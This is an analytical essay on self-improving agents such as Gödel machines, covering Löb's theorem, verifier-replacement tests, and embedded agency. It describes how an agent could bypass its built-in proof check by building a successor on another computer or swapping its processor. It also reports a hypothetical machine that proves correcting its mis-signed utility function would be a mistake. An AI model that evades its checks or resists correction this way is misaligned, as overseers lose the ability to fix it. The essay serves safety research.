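A meta-system $M$ consists of a verifier $V$ and a replacement rule $R$, and another meta-system $M'$ consists of $V'$ and $R'$. The meta-system $M'$ embeds in $M$ if $V$ admits every theorem that $V'$ admits, and $R$ would install every meta-system that $R'$ would install. The rule $R$ installs a candidate if $V$ accepts a proof that the candidate embeds in $M$.

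Because $R$ is part of $M$, a full description of $M$ inside $R$ would have to include the text of $R$, which includes the description, and so on without end. $R$ can instead contain a recipe for the description. Let $F(x)$ be the text of the whole meta-system with a blank, $x$, and let the rule in it refer to "the meta-system with code $\mathrm{sub}(x)$". Here $\mathrm{sub}(x)$ is the code of the text produced by writing the number $x$ in the blank of the text with code $x$. Let $f$ be the code of $F(x)$, and fill the blank with $f$. The result, $F(f)$, refers to the meta-system with code $\mathrm{sub}(f)$, which is $F(f)$ itself by the definition of sub.

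Suppose that the machine has proved inclusion of theorems for $V'$, and that $R'$ is a rule of the same form, with $M'$ as its standard. Let $E$ be the sentence "$M'$ embeds in $M$". To prove the part of $E$ that concerns the rules, the machine can reason in $T$ as follows:

1. Suppose that $E$ is provable and that $R'$ would install some meta-system $Z$. Then $V'$ accepts a proof that $Z$ embeds in $M'$.
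2. By inclusion, $V$ accepts some proof of this as well.
3. $V$ also accepts a proof of $E$, and embedding is transitive, so $V$ accepts a proof that $Z$ embeds in $M$.
4. Therefore $R$ would install $Z$, which is what $E$ requires.

This shows that $T$ proves $\Box E \to E$, so by Löb's theorem $T$ proves $E$, which is the proof the machine needs here. The same theorem prevents the machine from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. A successor with the rule "install anything" fails the test, because $E$ would then imply that $R$ installs anything too, and a sound $T$ doesn't prove that.

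Milawa, as Myreen and Davis describe it, avoids this construction by putting the switching rule in the kernel, outside the checker, so the rule applies to each new checker without the checker having to contain it. The user must prove that a new checker can prove only what the *initial* checker could have proved. This requirement can be stated in Milawa's logic because the initial checker is defined there as a function, as well as existing outside it as a program. A designer can therefore avoid most of the self-reference by keeping more of the machine fixed.

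### Could better axioms replace the second rule?

Wei Dai's alternative to a second rule was a set of axioms under which the machine could justify a new verifier only by proving it equivalent to the old one and faster. One such axiom might read

$$\mathrm{Same}(V', V) \land \mathrm{Faster}(V', V) \to EU(V') > EU(V)$$

where $EU(V)$ is the expected utility of running the machine with $V$ as its verifier. This would also give the machine a reason to prefer the faster of two equivalent verifiers, which the inclusion test does not.

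But an axiom, unlike a rule, is a premise that every other proof can use. In the machine that presses the shock button, a faster verifier may lead to more presses, and the hardware and reward axioms may let $T$ prove that $EU(V') < EU(V)$. If so, that would contradict the new axiom, so $T$ would prove every statement and the machine could justify any rewrite. The inclusion test can install a verifier that does no good, but it can't make $T$ inconsistent, because it adds no axiom to $T$.

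The "only" in Dai's proposal is also hard to establish. To know that $T$ offers no other route to the conclusion, the designer must know that certain sentences have no proof in $T$. Their unprovability implies that $T$ is consistent, so the designer would have to prove it in a different, stronger theory.

Yudkowsky asked which axioms would suffice. Expected utility depends on chains of conditional probabilities (the probability of B given A, then of C given A and B, and so on), and he could imagine exact theorems about such chains. He compared them to the proof that two ways of searching a game, minimax and alpha-beta, always find the same best score. Minimax search examines every line of play to a given depth, while alpha-beta search skips lines that can't affect the result. For example, if one move guarantees a score of 5, and the opponent has a reply to another move that holds the score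 to 3, the program needn't look at the other replies to that second move.

Yudkowsky knew of no literature on proving that a shortcut is *probably* useful, or on proving facts about expected utility over abstract models of the world. He also knew of none on what he called reflective expected utility, such as a proof that it is worth having a theorem prover that rewrites game-playing programs. He thought Gödel's results were likely to matter for reflective expected utility.

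Schmidhuber partly answers the point about probable conclusions with an example of a theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, a particular input pattern will appear within 15,597 steps with a probability above 998/1000. A formal system can therefore prove that an event in the environment is probable. But whether a computational shortcut works may depend on the answer to a mathematical question, and Schmidhuber's expectation is over possible environments, so it assigns no useful probability to an unproved conjecture.

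In *mathematical reasoning*, a later message to the SL4 list, Dai (2005) explained that the machine's initial policy inevitably relies on some such conjectures. For example, an agent that sends encrypted messages relies on the cipher being hard to break, which nobody can prove without at least settling whether P equals NP. Unless the machine proves this assumption false, it can't abandon it, because it can't prove that doing so won't lower expected utility. Conjectures that a cryptographer would revise in light of evidence are therefore in effect hard-wired. Dai added that more computing power might not help, because some natural mathematical questions may be independent of the usual axioms.

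### What have people formalised since?

The basic theory of expected utility now exists in machine-checked form, at least in part. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. A lottery here assigns probabilities to a finite set of outcomes, and an agent ranks lotteries. The theorem states that if the ranking obeys four axioms, some utility function $u$ represents it, so that the agent prefers whichever lottery $p$ has the higher value of

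$$EU(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x)$$

The axioms are completeness (the agent can compare any two lotteries), transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence requires that if the agent prefers $p$ to $r$, it keeps that preference when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity requires that if a lottery $q$ ranks between a better one, $p$, and a worse one, $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$ and another is worse.

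There appears to be a mistake in the continuity axiom as Li prints it. The usual version applies only if $q$ is strictly worse than $p$ and strictly better than $r$, but Li's also applies if $q$ is exactly as good as $p$. Let $p$ and $q$ both be "no shock" and let $r$ be "shock". The axiom then requires some mixture of shock and no shock to be strictly better than no shock, whereas independence requires every such mixture to be strictly worse. So no agent that strictly prefers anything to anything else can satisfy all the axioms. The textbook theorem isn't in doubt, and the axiom is easy to correct, though someone would have to check the Lean proof again. But Lean, like a Gödel machine's verifier, only checks that the conclusion follows from the axioms.

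*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action and the Wakker--Debreu--Koopmans* (2026) extends the mathematics to additive representation, in which the utility of an outcome is the sum of the utilities of its parts. A search of the main formal libraries found no earlier mechanisation of these results. Schmidhuber's sum of rewards over time has this additive form. However, a machine can't determine the value of a new verifier from theorems about how an agent ranks outcomes.

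For shortcuts that only probably help, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof of each rewrite with statistical evidence that it improves a specified objective. The system limits the risk of error over the whole series of rewrites. With a total allowance of 5%, for instance, it could allow 2.5% for the first decision, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5%. If the utility function stays fixed and the changes of state are faithful, with high probability no accepted rewrite lowers utility. Wu and colleagues don't guarantee that the system will find improvements, and they describe its guarantees as weaker than those of formal proof. The approach gives up Yudkowsky's goal of formally proving that a shortcut is probably good.

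*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out to prove that a different kind of self-improving program is equivalent to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The construction takes the axioms and the utility function from outside as read-only data, so whoever supplies them has to answer Yudkowsky's question about which axioms to use.

### Errors that the machine cannot correct

In the message Yudkowsky was answering, Dai had also warned that the axioms might contain bugs that had unintended consequences and that the AI couldn't fix. For example, the utility function might be carelessly defined, and he didn't see how anyone could define one safely for a general AI.

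Suppose the designer of the shock machine types +10 per press instead of −10. The machine can now prove that pressing twice as fast is an improvement. It can also prove that correcting the sign would be a mistake, because under its present utility function an hour of pressing is worth 600, and a corrected machine would stop pressing and earn nothing. The rule that prevents a Gödel machine from adopting a bogus utility function therefore also prevents it from replacing a bogus one it already has.

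A false axiom about the environment is a different problem, because observations can contradict it. Suppose the axioms imply that a sensor will read 0, but it reads 1. Schmidhuber's machine can record the reading as a theorem, which makes the theory inconsistent and allows any rewrite. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these cases, since an unexpected outcome doesn't strictly contradict a prediction with a probability below 1. Yudkowsky thought it desirable for an AI's reasoning to be paraconsistent, meaning that a contradiction doesn't let it prove everything. Michael Roy Ames had argued in a reply to Yudkowsky that an AI must check its improvements against the real world even when its axioms prove them correct. Neither of the two tests requires such a check.

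The inclusion test allows the machine to drop a false axiom, which Dai's requirement of equivalence would normally forbid. But the test doesn't rank the candidates that pass, so the machine has no particular reason to drop a false axiom rather than a true one. If the machine dropped the axioms that define utility, it might be unable to approve any further change to the object system.

Yudkowsky agreed with Dai's warning and called it "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell". Friendly AI is his term for AI that is safe and beneficial to people. He thought it hardly fair to hold the problem against Schmidhuber unless Schmidhuber planned to build the machine. He also didn't want to assume that a Friendly AI must have a utility function. Yudkowsky's proposed test for the object system compares expected utilities, so without a utility function the designer would need a different test.

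## Does the stricter test avoid Löb's theorem?

Löb's theorem prompted the division, and even with the right axioms and utility function, the division is worth having only if it avoids that theorem. It does for changes to the verifier, but whether it does for changes to the object system depends on whether the new object system will itself act on proofs. If so, the agent still needs a premise that it cannot prove.

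### Comparing two verifiers

An agent that wanted to show that everything a new verifier $V'$ accepts is true could argue in two steps:

$$\Box_{V'} A \;\to\; \Box_V A \;\to\; A$$

The step from $\Box_{V'} A$ to $\Box_V A$ is inclusion. The step from $\Box_V A$ to $A$ is the reflection principle for the current verifier, and $T$ can prove this step only for sentences it already proves. The test that Yudkowsky proposed for a new verifier requires only inclusion, so the agent never has to produce the proof of $\Box A \to A$ that Löb's theorem starts from.

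A proof of inclusion does not lead to the reflection principle, even indirectly, as the case of an identical copy shows. For a copy, inclusion is a truth of logic, so $T$ already proves everything that follows from it. If the reflection principle for some unprovable sentence followed from inclusion, $T$ would prove that instance, and by Löb's theorem $T$ would also prove the sentence, which is a contradiction.

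When $A$ is a contradiction, inclusion means that if the new verifier accepts $A$, so does the old one. Logicians have many such results, which they call relative consistency proofs. In the 1930s Gödel showed that if the other axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain so when one adds the axiom of choice. PA can prove this, although it cannot prove that either version of set theory is consistent. Similarly, the delivery agent can prove that its indexed verifier agrees with the slow one without knowing whether either is right.

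### Soundness along a line of verifiers

Yudkowsky did not write out a proof that the later verifiers stay sound, but a short induction is enough. Let $V_0$ be the first verifier, which checks proofs in $T$, and let $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on be its replacements. The machine installs $V_{n+1}$ only after $V_n$ has accepted a proof of the sentence

$$I_n: \quad \forall A\,\big(\Box_{V_{n+1}} A \to \Box_{V_n} A\big)$$

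If $T$ is sound, the argument runs as follows.

1. $V_0$ admits only true sentences, because it admits only theorems of $T$.
2. Suppose that $V_n$ admits only true sentences. It has admitted $I_n$, so $I_n$ is true.
3. By $I_n$, every sentence that $V_{n+1}$ admits is also one that $V_n$ admits, so it is true as well.

The soundness of the first theory therefore ensures that every verifier in the line is sound, however many replacements the machine makes. A machine that descends from Theory-1 to Theory-0, by contrast, uses up a level at each replacement.

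The axioms of a real delivery agent would probably contain mistakes, and then $T$ would not be sound. A weaker result still holds. If $T$ is right about what programs do, each $I_n$ is true. An axiom with the wrong driving time for a bridge may cause errors in every verifier in the line, but no later verifier can add a mistake of its own.

### What the agent itself can prove

This induction is a proof for the designer. An agent that reasons in $T$ cannot get past line 1, because "$V_0$ admits only true sentences" is the soundness claim that it can't prove. Once it has proved inclusion for a new verifier, it can prove the following for any sentence $A$:

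$$(\Box_V A \to A) \;\to\; (\Box_{V'} A \to A)$$

In words, if the present verifier can be trusted about $A$, so can the new one. The agent can show that the change introduces no new errors, but it cannot show that the present verifier had none.

It also cannot prove that its own rule for changing verifiers works. This too follows from Löb's theorem, though the argument is not in Yudkowsky's messages. Let $Z$ be a useless verifier that accepts every string as a proof of every sentence, and write $\bot$ for a contradiction.

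1. $Z$ admits everything, so the claim that $V$ admits every theorem of $Z$ amounts to the claim that $V$ admits a contradiction, $\Box\bot$.
2. The rule installs $Z$ if $V$ accepts a proof of that claim, which is to say, if $\Box\Box\bot$.
3. If the rule installs only verifiers whose theorems $V$ really admits, then $\Box\Box\bot \to \Box\bot$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this conditional only if it proves $\Box\bot$, its own inconsistency, and a sound theory doesn't.

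A sound $T$ never proves that $V$ admits everything, so the machine never installs $Z$. But the agent cannot prove that the machine will never install $Z$. It follows the inclusion rule because the designer built the rule in. If the rule itself had to pass the expected-utility test, the agent could not rule out that following it would one day ruin the verifier.

The designer also has to rely on something, since proving that $T$ is sound requires a theory stronger than $T$. But this adds no new assumption, because anyone who builds a machine to act on proofs in $T$ already relies on $T$ being sound.

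### A sorting routine and a planner

The expected-utility test for the object system requires a conclusion about the world, so the missing premise matters again. Schmidhuber's version counts the effects of all later rewrites, and Yudkowsky does not specify whether his should. On the simpler reading, the agent compares two object systems as if neither would ever change again, but even then it cannot approve some rewrites.

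Suppose that each morning the delivery agent sorts 200 parcels by address before the van can leave. Its routine compares every parcel with every other, which takes 19,900 comparisons and two minutes. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them, needs at most 1,345 comparisons, or about eight seconds at the same speed. The agent can prove by induction on the length of the list that both routines return the same order. Since each minute of delay reduces utility by 1 unit, it can also prove that switching to merge sort would gain almost 2 units a day. Neither proof depends on what the verifier will accept in future, so Löb's theorem is not relevant.

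Suppose the agent drives a fixed round that takes 35 minutes. A candidate planner would search each night for a proof that some other round is shorter, and would switch to that round if the verifier accepted the proof. Adopting this planner seems harmless. Suppose also that a round through the harbour actually takes 60 minutes, and let $F$ be the false sentence "the harbour round takes less than 35 minutes". $T$ can prove from the street axioms that $F$ is false.

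To show that the candidate won't be misled into driving the harbour round, the agent must prove $\Box F \to F$. Since $T$ refutes $F$, this is equivalent to proving that $F$ has no proof in $T$. If $T$ were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including $F$, so the absence of a proof of $F$ implies that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, $T$ cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove $\Box F \to F$ either. The agent can prove that the harbour round takes an hour, but it can't prove that the new planner will never choose that round on the basis of a proof that it takes less than 35 minutes. It therefore can't prove that the planner will do better than the fixed round.

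Both programs concern the same parcels and streets, but they reach their decisions differently. A planner that added up the driving times of the streets in each round and chose the smallest total would be like the sorting routine. The agent could prove that the additions were correct and install the planner. A designer can therefore avoid some of the trouble by having the object system calculate answers wherever a calculation is enough, and keeping proof for the rest.

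If a planner's search is limited, $T$ can check its finite number of candidate proofs one by one and confirm that none leads to $F$, but the agent then has to carry out the planner's search in advance. Paul Christiano argued something similar in a LessWrong post dated 10 December on the archive GreaterWrong (2011). He thought that a machine can prove particular rewrites safe, but that a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs applies if a faster successor will consider a rich enough set of proofs that some rewrite is an improvement. The machine can then show that acting on those proofs is safe only if it can prove directly that the rewrite is an improvement, in which case it may as well commit to the rewrite now. Christiano presented this as an informal argument because a fully formal version had turned out to be very difficult.

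### Where could the missing assumption go?

Yudkowsky's proposal covers such rewrites by assuming $\mathrm{Correct}(V)$, which states that the verifier admits only correct theorems about the object level. $T$ cannot prove this assumption, even though it is limited to the object level. $F$ is an object-level sentence, about a van and a harbour, so $\mathrm{Correct}(V)$ implies $\Box F \to F$, and with it the consistency of $T$. The designer therefore has to add the assumption somewhere without a proof from $T$, or do without it.

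Suppose the designer gives the agent a theory $T^*$ whose axioms state that $T^*$'s own verifier is correct about the object level. Then $T^*$ proves $\Box^* F \to F$, where $\Box^*$ means "provable in $T^*$". $T^*$ therefore proves $F$ by Löb's theorem, but it also proves from the street axioms that $F$ is false. This makes $T^*$ inconsistent, so the agent can use it to justify any rewrite, including an unsafe one.

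**In a stronger theory.** Let $T^+$ be $T$ plus the axiom $\mathrm{Correct}(V)$, where $V$ still checks proofs in $T$. If $T$ is sound, so is $T^+$. Suppose the agent judges changes to its object system with a verifier $V^+$ for $T^+$, while the planner keeps using $V$. In $T^+$, the agent can show that the candidate planner never makes its round longer, because the planner changes the round only when $V$ accepts a proof that another is shorter, and such proofs are correct. If the agent can also show that the planner has some chance of finding a shorter round, the candidate passes.

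The unproved assumption is now about $T^+$, because the agent acts on theorems of $T^+$ without a proof that $V^+$ is correct. A planner that acted on proofs in $T^+$ would need a further theory above $T^+$. For an undivided machine, this would start the descent from Theory-1 to Theory-0.

A divided machine can keep its object system at $T$ and its meta-system at $T^+$ permanently, so neither loses strength as the machine rewrites itself. $V^+$ can approve one planner after another, as long as each acts only on proofs in $T$, and the inclusion test lets the machine replace $V^+$ with a faster program for the same theory. Yudkowsky did not describe this arrangement. It works only if the expected-utility test ignores later rewrites. Otherwise the value of a planner depends partly on what $V^+$ will approve in future, and the agent would need to know that $V^+$ is correct. For the same reason,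 the agent can't justify a faster proof searcher whose benefit comes from finding more rewrites for $V^+$ to approve.

It seems to be the best of the three options for a designer who trusts $T$, because anyone who believes that $T$ is sound already believes $\mathrm{Correct}(V)$. One drawback is that the part of the agent that acts in the world can never use all the mathematics that the verifier accepts.

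If the agent has only $T$, it can install the sorting routine, the planner that adds up driving times and the indexed verifier. It cannot install the planner that acts on later proofs, or speed up its proof searcher just to find more improvements. This is a serious loss, because much of the appeal of a self-improving machine is that it can get better at finding improvements.

Christiano described a partial way around this in reply to a question about his post. A machine that can prove that its object-level program always does better with more time can speed up its proof search and commit itself to spending less time on it. Suppose the delivery agent searches for proofs for an hour each night. At double speed, it could do the same search in half an hour and load the van in the other half. If it makes any resulting rewrites at the same times as before, the only difference is the extra half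 hour of loading, whose value the agent may be able to derive from its axioms about parcels and streets. It doesn't have to prove that the rewrites are good, because they are the same either way. If it spent the half hour on more proof search, it would face the original difficulty of showing that the additional rewrites were safe.

This also answers Yudkowsky's complaint about the shock button in one kind of case. A proof that two systems behave alike can support a proof that one is better, as long as the agent has a use for the saved time and can independently establish the value of that use.

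### The dispute of 2011

Seven years after the mailing-list thread, the participants in *AI reflection problem* argued over whether Wei Dai had solved the problem at the start. The post grew out of a talk that Yudkowsky gave at the 2011 Singularity Summit, and its author began with a different solution. The idea was to avoid the phrase "there is a proof of $A$" and treat each proof separately. Write $\mathrm{Prf}(t, A)$ for "the number $t$ codes a proof of $A$". The proposed principle was

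$$\forall t\, \forall A\,\big(\mathrm{Prf}(t, A) \to A\big)$$

One participant objected that this is the reflection principle again. If some number codes a proof of $A$, the principle applies to that number and yields $A$. This holds whichever number it is, so the result is "if there is a proof of $A$, then $A$".

The principle could instead be an infinite list of statements, one for each particular $t$ and $A$. The post cites a paper by the logician Sergei Artemov for the claim that an ordinary theory can derive all of these, and another participant agreed. If $t$ codes a proof of $A$, then $T$ proves $A$ by the same steps. If it doesn't, $T$ can establish this by checking $t$, and the conditional holds because its premise is false.

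But the agent has to decide on a new verifier before it has seen the proofs that the verifier will accept. It needs a single statement that covers all of them, and $T$ can prove each case separately without proving that statement. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is an example. For each ordinary number, this theory proves that the number does not code a proof of PA's inconsistency, yet it also proves that some number does. In a passage the participants discussed, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines asking the theory which number that is. The theory implies that it is larger than any number one names, but never identifies it.

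The separate statements do let the agent trust a proof once it has that proof. It could check each proof with the new verifier first, then recheck the accepted ones with the old verifier. But if the old verifier takes 10 seconds and the new one takes 1 second, every proof that both accept takes 11 seconds. The agent would save time only on the proofs that the new verifier rejects.

The participant who had objected that the first principle was the reflection principle again also brought up Dai's test and thought it was correct. The post's author agreed and rewrote the post to credit Dai. A participant corrected the new formula to an equivalence between the two provers, which becomes a tautology when they are identical. The test's supporters were right that a machine can prove such an equivalence, which was the question Dai was addressing.

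Another participant replied that to act on the equivalence, the agent would have to choose actions that are good *if it is consistent*, and that it couldn't justify copying that rule. This is the earlier objection about decision rules.

The participant's one-sentence reason can be spelled out. Under a plain decision rule, the agent takes an action when $T$ proves that the action is good. Under a conditional rule, it takes the action when $T$ proves that, if $T$ is consistent, the action is good. Here "good" stands for a claim that a finite calculation would refute if it were false, such as "the van never enters the harbour". If $T$ proved a false claim of this kind, it would also prove the refutation, and so be inconsistent. A consistent $T$ therefore proves only true claims of this kind.

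An agent with the conditional rule can therefore justify a copy that uses the plain rule, because this requires only the consistency of $T$, which the agent's rule lets it assume. It cannot justify a copy that uses the conditional rule. Proving in $T$ that an action is good if $T$ is consistent is the same as proving in $T + \mathrm{Con}(T)$ that the action is good, so the agent would have to know that $T + \mathrm{Con}(T)$ is consistent, and it may assume only that $T$ is. The agent can thus hand over to a successor with the plain rule, but that successor cannot justify another of the same kind. This is the step from Theory-1 to Theory-0 in another form.

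The objection is decisive against Dai's test as an addition to Schmidhuber's machine, which can change its decision rule like everything else and must justify every change by its utility. It has less force against Yudkowsky's division, where the designer has set the rule that a proof of inclusion is enough to install a verifier, and the machine never has to show that this rule is good. The objection regains its force if the agent can rewrite that rule, or if it tries to install an object system that itself follows the conditional rule.

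Someone in the discussion also asked why consistency should matter at all. They suggested that the machine should work out the consequences of becoming the new system, across the possible worlds that fit its observations, and prefer the better ones. This calculation would be enormous but not logically impossible. The reply was that the machine has to predict what the new system will do, which depends on what the new system will prove. Without a proof that the new system is consistent, or a way to estimate the probability that it is, the machine cannot calculate the expected utility of becoming it.

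The delivery agent shows how much a probability would help. Suppose that the planner that relies on later proofs would average 30 minutes a round if the verifier is correct and 60 minutes if it isn't, and that the agent gives the verifier a 99.9% chance of being correct. The expected utility of the planner is then

$$0.999 \times (-30) + 0.001 \times (-60) = -30.03$$

which is well above the $-35$ of the fixed round. But the Gödel machine averages only over possible states of the environment, and whether $V$ ever accepts a proof of $F$ is a mathematical question, so the machine has no 99.9% to put into the sum.

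After reading Yudkowsky's 2004 message, one participant suggested setting Löb's theorem aside and asking whether a Gödel machine would make even one improvement to itself. In Schmidhuber's version of the test, the value of continuing to search includes every improvement the machine might find later, so the first rewrite it accepts would probably have to be close to the best possible. This isn't a problem in simple cases. If the machine can press a lever that gives it the maximum reward, it can prove that always pressing the lever is optimal without any premise about the verifier, because nothing it might prove later could beat the maximum. In harder cases, the best strategy may not be computable, or the machine's axioms may be too weak to prove that it is best. The participant could find no convincing reason why the search should ever succeed in those cases, and thought Löb's theorem was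 only one of many possible obstacles.

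## Does the division hold when the agent builds another agent or changes its own hardware?

Yudkowsky's two tests apply only when a machine rewrites its own stored program. An agent with a body can also write a program on a second computer, or open its own cabinet and swap the processor, and neither action goes through the part of the machine that requires a proof.

### Two routes to the same successor

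In Schmidhuber's machine, the running program can write to an output variable, which might steer a robot, or it can hand control to *switchprog*. Only handing over control needs a proof, so the initial problem solver sends outputs to the world unchecked from the start.

Suppose the delivery agent has a robot arm for loading parcels and a spare computer in the depot. The inclusion test prevents it from installing a verifier that uses $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ as an axiom. But it could use the arm to type a complete new agent containing that verifier into the spare computer, give the new agent control of the van and switch the old machine off. A participant in *AI reflection problem* called this a "weird asymmetry" between the agents a Gödel machine will turn into and those it will let replace it by other means. Because of this asymmetry, the participant didn't count comparing the new design with the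 old as a solution, but accepted that it avoids some of the difficulties with Löb's theorem.

The asymmetry can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose its object system takes only actions that it can prove raise expected utility. The inclusion test lets the agent replace its verifier with an exact copy. But the agent can't justify running a copy of itself on the spare computer to drive a second van. Whether that raises expected utility depends on whether the theorems the copy accepts are true, which the agent can't prove.

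A designer could extend the inclusion test to every successor, wherever it runs, but would then need a rule for recognising which actions create one. Typing an agent into the spare computer clearly does. It is less clear whether the agent creates a successor when it hires a routing service to choose the rounds from now on, or leaves a file that the machine reads when it restarts. Whether changing a line of code would be good or bad is an ordinary question about consequences, and the object system can evaluate changes to its own code as easily as changes to any other file within the arm's reach.

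Yudkowsky's later work doesn't rely on the distinction. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), he and Marcello Herreshoff model self-modification as a decision to approve the construction of a very similar agent. Replacing oneself is then the case in which the builder hands over to what it has built, and one criterion covers both routes. (Set up in the obvious way, that criterion runs into Löb's theorem.)

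### Can the meta-system keep the object system in line?

One reply is that the object system runs only because the meta-system approved it. A strong enough meta-system would approve only object systems that respect its decisions, so it would never approve one that was going to build a forbidden successor. On this view, the objection holds only if the object system predicts better than the meta-system.

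The reply depends on the meta-system being able to predict what a candidate will do. This is easy for some programs. If a planner's only output is a list of streets, the agent can prove from the code that the planner never sends a command to the arm. If the planner controls the arm and learns from experience, the agent has to foresee what it will learn. If the planner acts on later proofs, the agent again needs the premise that those proofs are right. A planner is useful largely because it finds plans nobody has worked out in advance, which also makes its behavior hard to predict.

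The reply also assumes that the meta-system approved the object system now running, but the designer supplies Schmidhuber's initial problem solver. A participant in *AI reflection problem* sketched a design in which the first object program does nothing until an unchangeable meta-program finds a better one. This avoids relying on an unapproved object program, but the machine is idle in the meantime.

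Finally, the expected-utility test doesn't require a new object system to respect the inclusion test. If the agent can prove that a new object system would deliver parcels faster by building an agent with a stronger verifier on the spare computer, that object system passes. The decision may be a good one, but the inclusion test then no longer limits which proofs end up controlling the van. To keep the limit, the designer would have to add a requirement such as "the new object system never builds an agent whose verifier fails the inclusion test", and the agent would have to prove that every candidate meets it.

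### Agents outside the world

An agent can prove such things only if its model of the world includes the agent itself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, is the standard example of an agent whose model leaves it out. AIXI gives each environment $\nu$ in a very large class the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets eight times the weight of one whose shortest program is 13 bits long. AIXI updates these weights on its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

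Each environment in the class receives actions and returns observations and rewards, but none contains the calculation that chooses the actions. The model can represent an action that wrecks a van, because the van is in the environment, but not one that wrecks the calculation, and the next action always comes from the same formula. The participant who proposed the unchangeable meta-program admitted that it shares this drawback, since the object program might destroy the hardware of both "with its mining claws". Another participant asked whether any solution would force the meta-program to reason about itself and about what the object program might do to it. The proposer agreed, and called this family of questions the most important one they didn't know how to answer.

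AIXI can't represent building an equal either. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, AIXI's environments are all lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approximate their probabilities from below. AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI lies outside this class. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that the commonly asserted failures of this kind occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts both its own actions and its observations.

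The Gödel machine does better, because its axioms describe its code and hardware. But Schmidhuber's hardware axioms cover how the machine's own operations change its state, and his environment axioms cover only the inputs it receives. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, conclude that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can predict, even in principle, that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. They allow one restricted exception, in which outsiders submit new code with a proof for the machine to check. "Even in principle" may be too strong. In Schmidhuber's notation, the machine's next state, $F(s, Env)$, depends on the environment as well as the present state. A designer could perhaps add axioms under which a flood in the depot changes the machine's memory, though Schmidhuber lists none.

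Hardware changes also pass the inclusion test. If the arm installs a new processor, the verifier's text stays the same, so inclusion is a truth of logic. But if the new processor sometimes treats two different sentences as equal, the verifier will accept invalid proofs. To rule this out, the agent would have to compare how the old and new processors physically behave, and it can't prove facts about silicon with the certainty of arithmetic.

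Benja Fallenstein suggested a way to split the work in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). The machine proves how a program would behave on an ideal computer, then uses probabilistic reasoning and error correction for the real one. For example, three processors could run the verifier and take a majority vote. If each errs independently on one proof in a million, two or more will err on the same proof about three times in a trillion. The errors stop being independent if the arm takes all three replacement processors from the same faulty batch.

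### Agents that the world computes

An embedded agent is part of its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of such agents, notes that they must reason about themselves as physical systems whose parts "can be modified" and "can work at cross purposes". Orseau and Ring had already built up a formal definition of such an agent in two stages.

In their space-embedded version, the environment stores the agent's policy, which consists of its code and memory. At each step the current policy outputs an action and a proposal for the next policy, so a rewrite is one more output to the environment. The environment returns an observation and the policy that will run next, which may be the proposed policy, a damaged version of it, or something a programmer wrote instead. A computer outside the environment, with unlimited power, still runs the policy. In the space-time-embedded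 version, the environment runs the policy instead, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

Actions and observations then no longer need separate symbols, and the value of a history becomes

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, and $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of earlier contents. The distribution $\rho$ describes how the world behaves, $u$ gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs within some length limit.

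Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may enter the square and destroy the heart, so a good initial square must be able to avoid them. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may disappear. Because utility depends only on the heart, nobody has to decide whether the later pattern is the same agent or a successor.

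If utility depends on parcel deliveries instead, rewriting the verifier, typing an agent into the spare computer and changing the processor are all events in one world, and the same formula assigns a value to each, with no separate rule for the meta-system. An initial program could still apply the inclusion test to its own rewrites, but it would score well only if doing so got the parcels delivered.

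An embedded environment can also react to the agent's code as well as its behaviour. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives every other agent the maximum reward. In a less contrived case, a new verifier might return the same verdicts as the old one but use so much power that it drains the van's battery.

None of this gives an agent a way to recognise a good successor. Orseau and Ring avoid the problem of self-reference by calculating the value of each initial program from outside and choosing the best, whether or not that program can reason about itself. The programmers make this choice and would need to know $\rho$, but Orseau and Ring concede that we greatly lack insight into it. When Fallenstein and Soares later had agents of this kind reason by proof, the Löbian obstacle returned.

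### Steinhardt and Fallenstein on checkable successors

Later in 2013, Fallenstein argued about the obstacle with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, in the comments on Muehlhauser's *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013). Steinhardt doubted that Löb's theorem was a sensible place to start. He argued that people predict their own behaviour without running into the obstacle, and that researchers in program analysis routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for all programs.

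His proposal resembles Yudkowsky's division. A program runs in a loop in which one component chooses an action, another updates the state of the world, and a third calculates the utility. Only the component that chooses actions is replaceable. A replacement might have to satisfy

$$\exists N\; \forall n > N:\; \mathrm{utility}_2(n) > \mathrm{utility}(n)$$

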